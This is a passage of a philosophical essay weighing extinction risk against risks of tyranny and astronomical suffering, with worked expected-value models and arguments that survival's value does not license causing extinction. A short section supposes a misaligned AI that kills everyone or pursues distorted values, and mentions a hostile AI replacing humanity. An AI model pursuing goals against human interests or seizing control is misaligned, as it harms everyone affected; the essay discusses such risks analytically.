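On the symmetric view, whether a tyranny is slightly better or slightly worse than extinction makes little difference to the threshold, since both kinds lose nearly all of the future's value. Even someone who gives suffering five times the weight of happiness would accept nearly two percentage points of extra risk of brutal totalitarianism to remove three points of extinction risk. But with that weight, a policy that removed ten points of extinction risk and added one point of risk of astronomical suffering would do more harm than good.

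These thresholds assume that humanity will flourish if it survives and avoids the bad future. With the mixture of futures used earlier to express Parfit's doubts (a 10% chance of flourishing, 85% of the mediocre future and 5% of astronomical suffering), V is only 825, and the threshold for astronomical suffering on the symmetric view rises from 2 to about 10.7. If V is negative, preventing extinction is bad even when it has no side effects.

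The rule also changes if the policy prevents something milder than extinction. Many of the disasters that Bostrom's hypothesis covers would devastate civilization but leave survivors. In the earlier example, a collapse with a 90% chance of recovery lost 872 units. To justify a given increase in the risk of permanent brutal totalitarianism, a policy would have to reduce the risk of such a collapse by more than nine times as much. This seems a serious problem for anyone who defends permanent surveillance as a way to prevent wars or plagues that civilization would probably survive.

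### Is preventing extinction good on balance?

Any value of V assumes something about how well the future will go. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz first try to settle this by extending today's world into space, but the answer depends on how much animals count. There are about 10,000 times as many wild vertebrates as humans, and at least 100 million times as many insects and spiders. Their model gives a positive total if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and a negative one if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human counts a ten-thousandth as much by the first method and a hundredth as much by the second, so by the second method the suffering of wild animals can outweigh the happiness of people.

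Their main argument is that powerful descendants will probably care about some of the things we value, or about things that don't matter to us either way. These descendants are very unlikely to want exactly what we think is bad, so their efforts should make the future better on average.

The weakness of this argument is that people can cause enormous suffering without wanting it. Someone in 1921 who expected growing concern for animals to reduce the suffering people caused them would have been badly wrong, because factory farming greatly increased it. A good future may also be harder to produce than a bad one, because a single flaw can spoil it, while intense pain alone can make a life terrible.

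Brauner and Grosse-Holz also point out that if we died out, aliens, another species from Earth or an uncontrolled AI might settle the universe instead, and might treat other minds worse than we would. Even someone who thinks human expansion into space would be bad could therefore want humanity to survive. But if there is a 10% chance that others would settle the same region, their expansion would have to be more than ten times as bad as ours for this argument to work. They would probably also start later and reach less of space.

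Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the value of reducing extinction risk ranges from neutral to extremely positive across most views that judge actions by their consequences. Brian Tomasik, an early writer on s-risks, and Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering are among those who would rather improve the futures in which we survive. In their view, reducing extinction risk also makes some horrifying futures more likely, and it would be better to prevent those.

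The table below illustrates the difference, using the 10%, 85% and 5% mixture and a 20% risk of extinction.

| Change | Suffering counts equally | Suffering counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Cut extinction risk from 20% to 19% | +8 | −79 |
| If we survive, cut the chance of astronomical suffering from 5% to 4%, with the mediocre future instead | +68 | +140 |

The lower row is positive in both columns, so people who disagree about whether survival is good can still agree to make the worst futures less likely. That is the best argument for working on quality. The table doesn't show whether the two changes are equally easy to make, and the possibility that they aren't is also the strongest objection to MacAskill's case for improving good futures. Supporters of work on quality reply that few people have looked for ways to do it, and that avoiding a broad class of terrible futures may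 be easier than steering towards one excellent future.

### When an AI is almost what we wanted

Some people who want to prevent s-risks worry that an AI with nearly the right goals could be worse than one with entirely wrong goals. An AI that cared only about calculating digits of pi might kill everyone and fill space with machines that feel nothing. An AI that cared about people would keep them alive and might create many more, so an error in its goals could do them great harm. For example, it might value the number of conscious beings and ignore how they feel. It might also be easier for an enemy to threaten, because it would care what happened to hostages.

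Suppose research on controlling AI moves a probability s from the worthless outcome to flourishing and a probability n from the worthless outcome to astronomical suffering. On the symmetric view, the research is good if s is greater than n. If suffering counts five times as much, s must be more than 11 times n.

Nobody has good evidence about this ratio. A wholly misaligned AI could also cause vast suffering as a side effect of pursuing its goals. The worry is a better reason to change how people do alignment research than to stop it. For instance, developers could look for designs in which a mistake produces an AI that does nothing instead of one that pursues a distorted version of our values.

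### Uncertainty about values and risk

People who are unsure which account of value is right could average the accounts, weighted by their confidence in each. Mogensen shows that averaging tends to lower the value of survival. Someone equally confident in the total view and in a critical level of 2 would act roughly as if certain of a critical level of 1. On the 10%, 85% and 5% mixture, the total view values survival at +825 and the critical-level view at −1,175, so the average is −175, slightly worse than extinction. A critical level below zero would raise the average, but no plausible view of this kind has one.

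This average leaves out accounts based on continuity or a shared human project, which favour survival more strongly. It is also meaningful only if the accounts measure value on the same scale, as was true of the average of the safe and ambitious options. The result therefore gives good reason to doubt that survival is obviously valuable, but only weak support for the conclusion that survival isn't valuable.

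Attitudes to risk matter too. Mogensen discusses a model by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew in which humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a long and happy future, worth 10^19, and a 1 in 10 million chance of a long and miserable one, worth −10^19. There is also a 1% chance of early extinction, and otherwise the future is mediocre, worth 10^11. By ordinary expected value, survival is far better than extinction, because the happy future adds 10^14 and the miserable one subtracts only 10^12.

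Now suppose we are cautious and treat a probability p of reaching at least a given level of value as if it were p². The happy future's probability of 1 in 100,000 counts as 1 in 10 billion, so it adds only 10^9 to the value of survival. Squaring also slightly lowers the chance of avoiding the miserable future, which doubles that future's weight. Survival is then worth about −1.9 × 10^12, so extinction is better.

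Mogensen objects that extinction is also a gamble, since a hostile AI might take our place. He also shows that caution matters much less once we account for our uncertainty about welfare elsewhere in the universe. In his example, even an extremely cautious person would prefer survival if there is a 20% chance that life elsewhere is enormously happy and a 20% chance that it is enormously miserable. Like the average view, the cautious rule then makes the value of our survival depend on distant populations, which someone might take as a reason to reject the rule.

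### Measures that reduce both dangers

Often no trade-off is necessary. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that efforts to prevent extinction tend to promote peace and cooperation between countries, which also make it easier to develop dangerous technology safely. Bostrom lists limited steps against biological weapons that don't require watching everyone, such as tracking key materials, checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers and improving air filters.

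Some measures protect survival without improving what follows. A shelter might save some people from a disaster, but the survivors might build a crueller world. Other measures mainly make tyranny less likely. Forethought suggests sharing power over advanced AI among several countries and companies, and adding clauses that make major treaties expire unless people renew them. Such a clause would be especially useful in a treaty creating a world government, since the 5% loss would last only as long as people thought the protection was worth it. But a government strong enough to stop every terrorist might also be strong enough to ignore the clause.

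### Why the ranking doesn't permit causing extinction

Someone who concludes that survival is likely to be worse than extinction might spend her money on something other than asteroid defence. That wouldn't make it permissible for her to help cause extinction. Mogensen distinguishes which outcomes are better from what we ought to do, and leaves open that what we ought to do may also depend on other things.

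Rights are the most obvious of these. A doctor may believe, perhaps correctly, that a patient would be better off dead, but she may not kill him without his consent. Causing human extinction by force would kill billions of people, nearly all of whom want to live. The suffering it was meant to prevent would mostly be that of other people, many of them not yet born, so the killing couldn't even count as a mercy to the victims.

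People who think only consequences matter don't accept rights as a separate reason, but they have other reasons. The ranking is very uncertain, since a small change in the critical level, the weight on suffering or the expected number of animals can reverse it. Survival also has option value, though Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it is small, because people who didn't care would probably control the worst futures.

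A further danger arises when many people can act alone. Suppose 1,000 people each had the means to end the world, and each had a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that doing so would be best. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would do it would be over 99.99%. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Anyone who is almost alone in thinking that humanity should end has good reason to suspect that she is mistaken.

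An attempt to cause human extinction would also probably fail, and a failed attempt could cause much of the suffering it was meant to prevent. It might kill billions and leave the survivors in a brutal world. It would give governments a strong excuse to introduce the surveillance that makes permanent tyranny easier. Nearly everyone would regard the people responsible as enemies and be less willing to listen to anyone else who wanted to reduce suffering. People who care most about suffering can achieve much more by cooperating with those who want humanity to survive, since both groups have reason to prevent wars, cruel regimes and badly designed AI.

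These practical reasons don't apply to Smart's benevolent world-exploder, whose weapon is certain to kill everyone painlessly. Most people would still think he had no right to decide for everyone else, whether or not the future he prevented would have been good.
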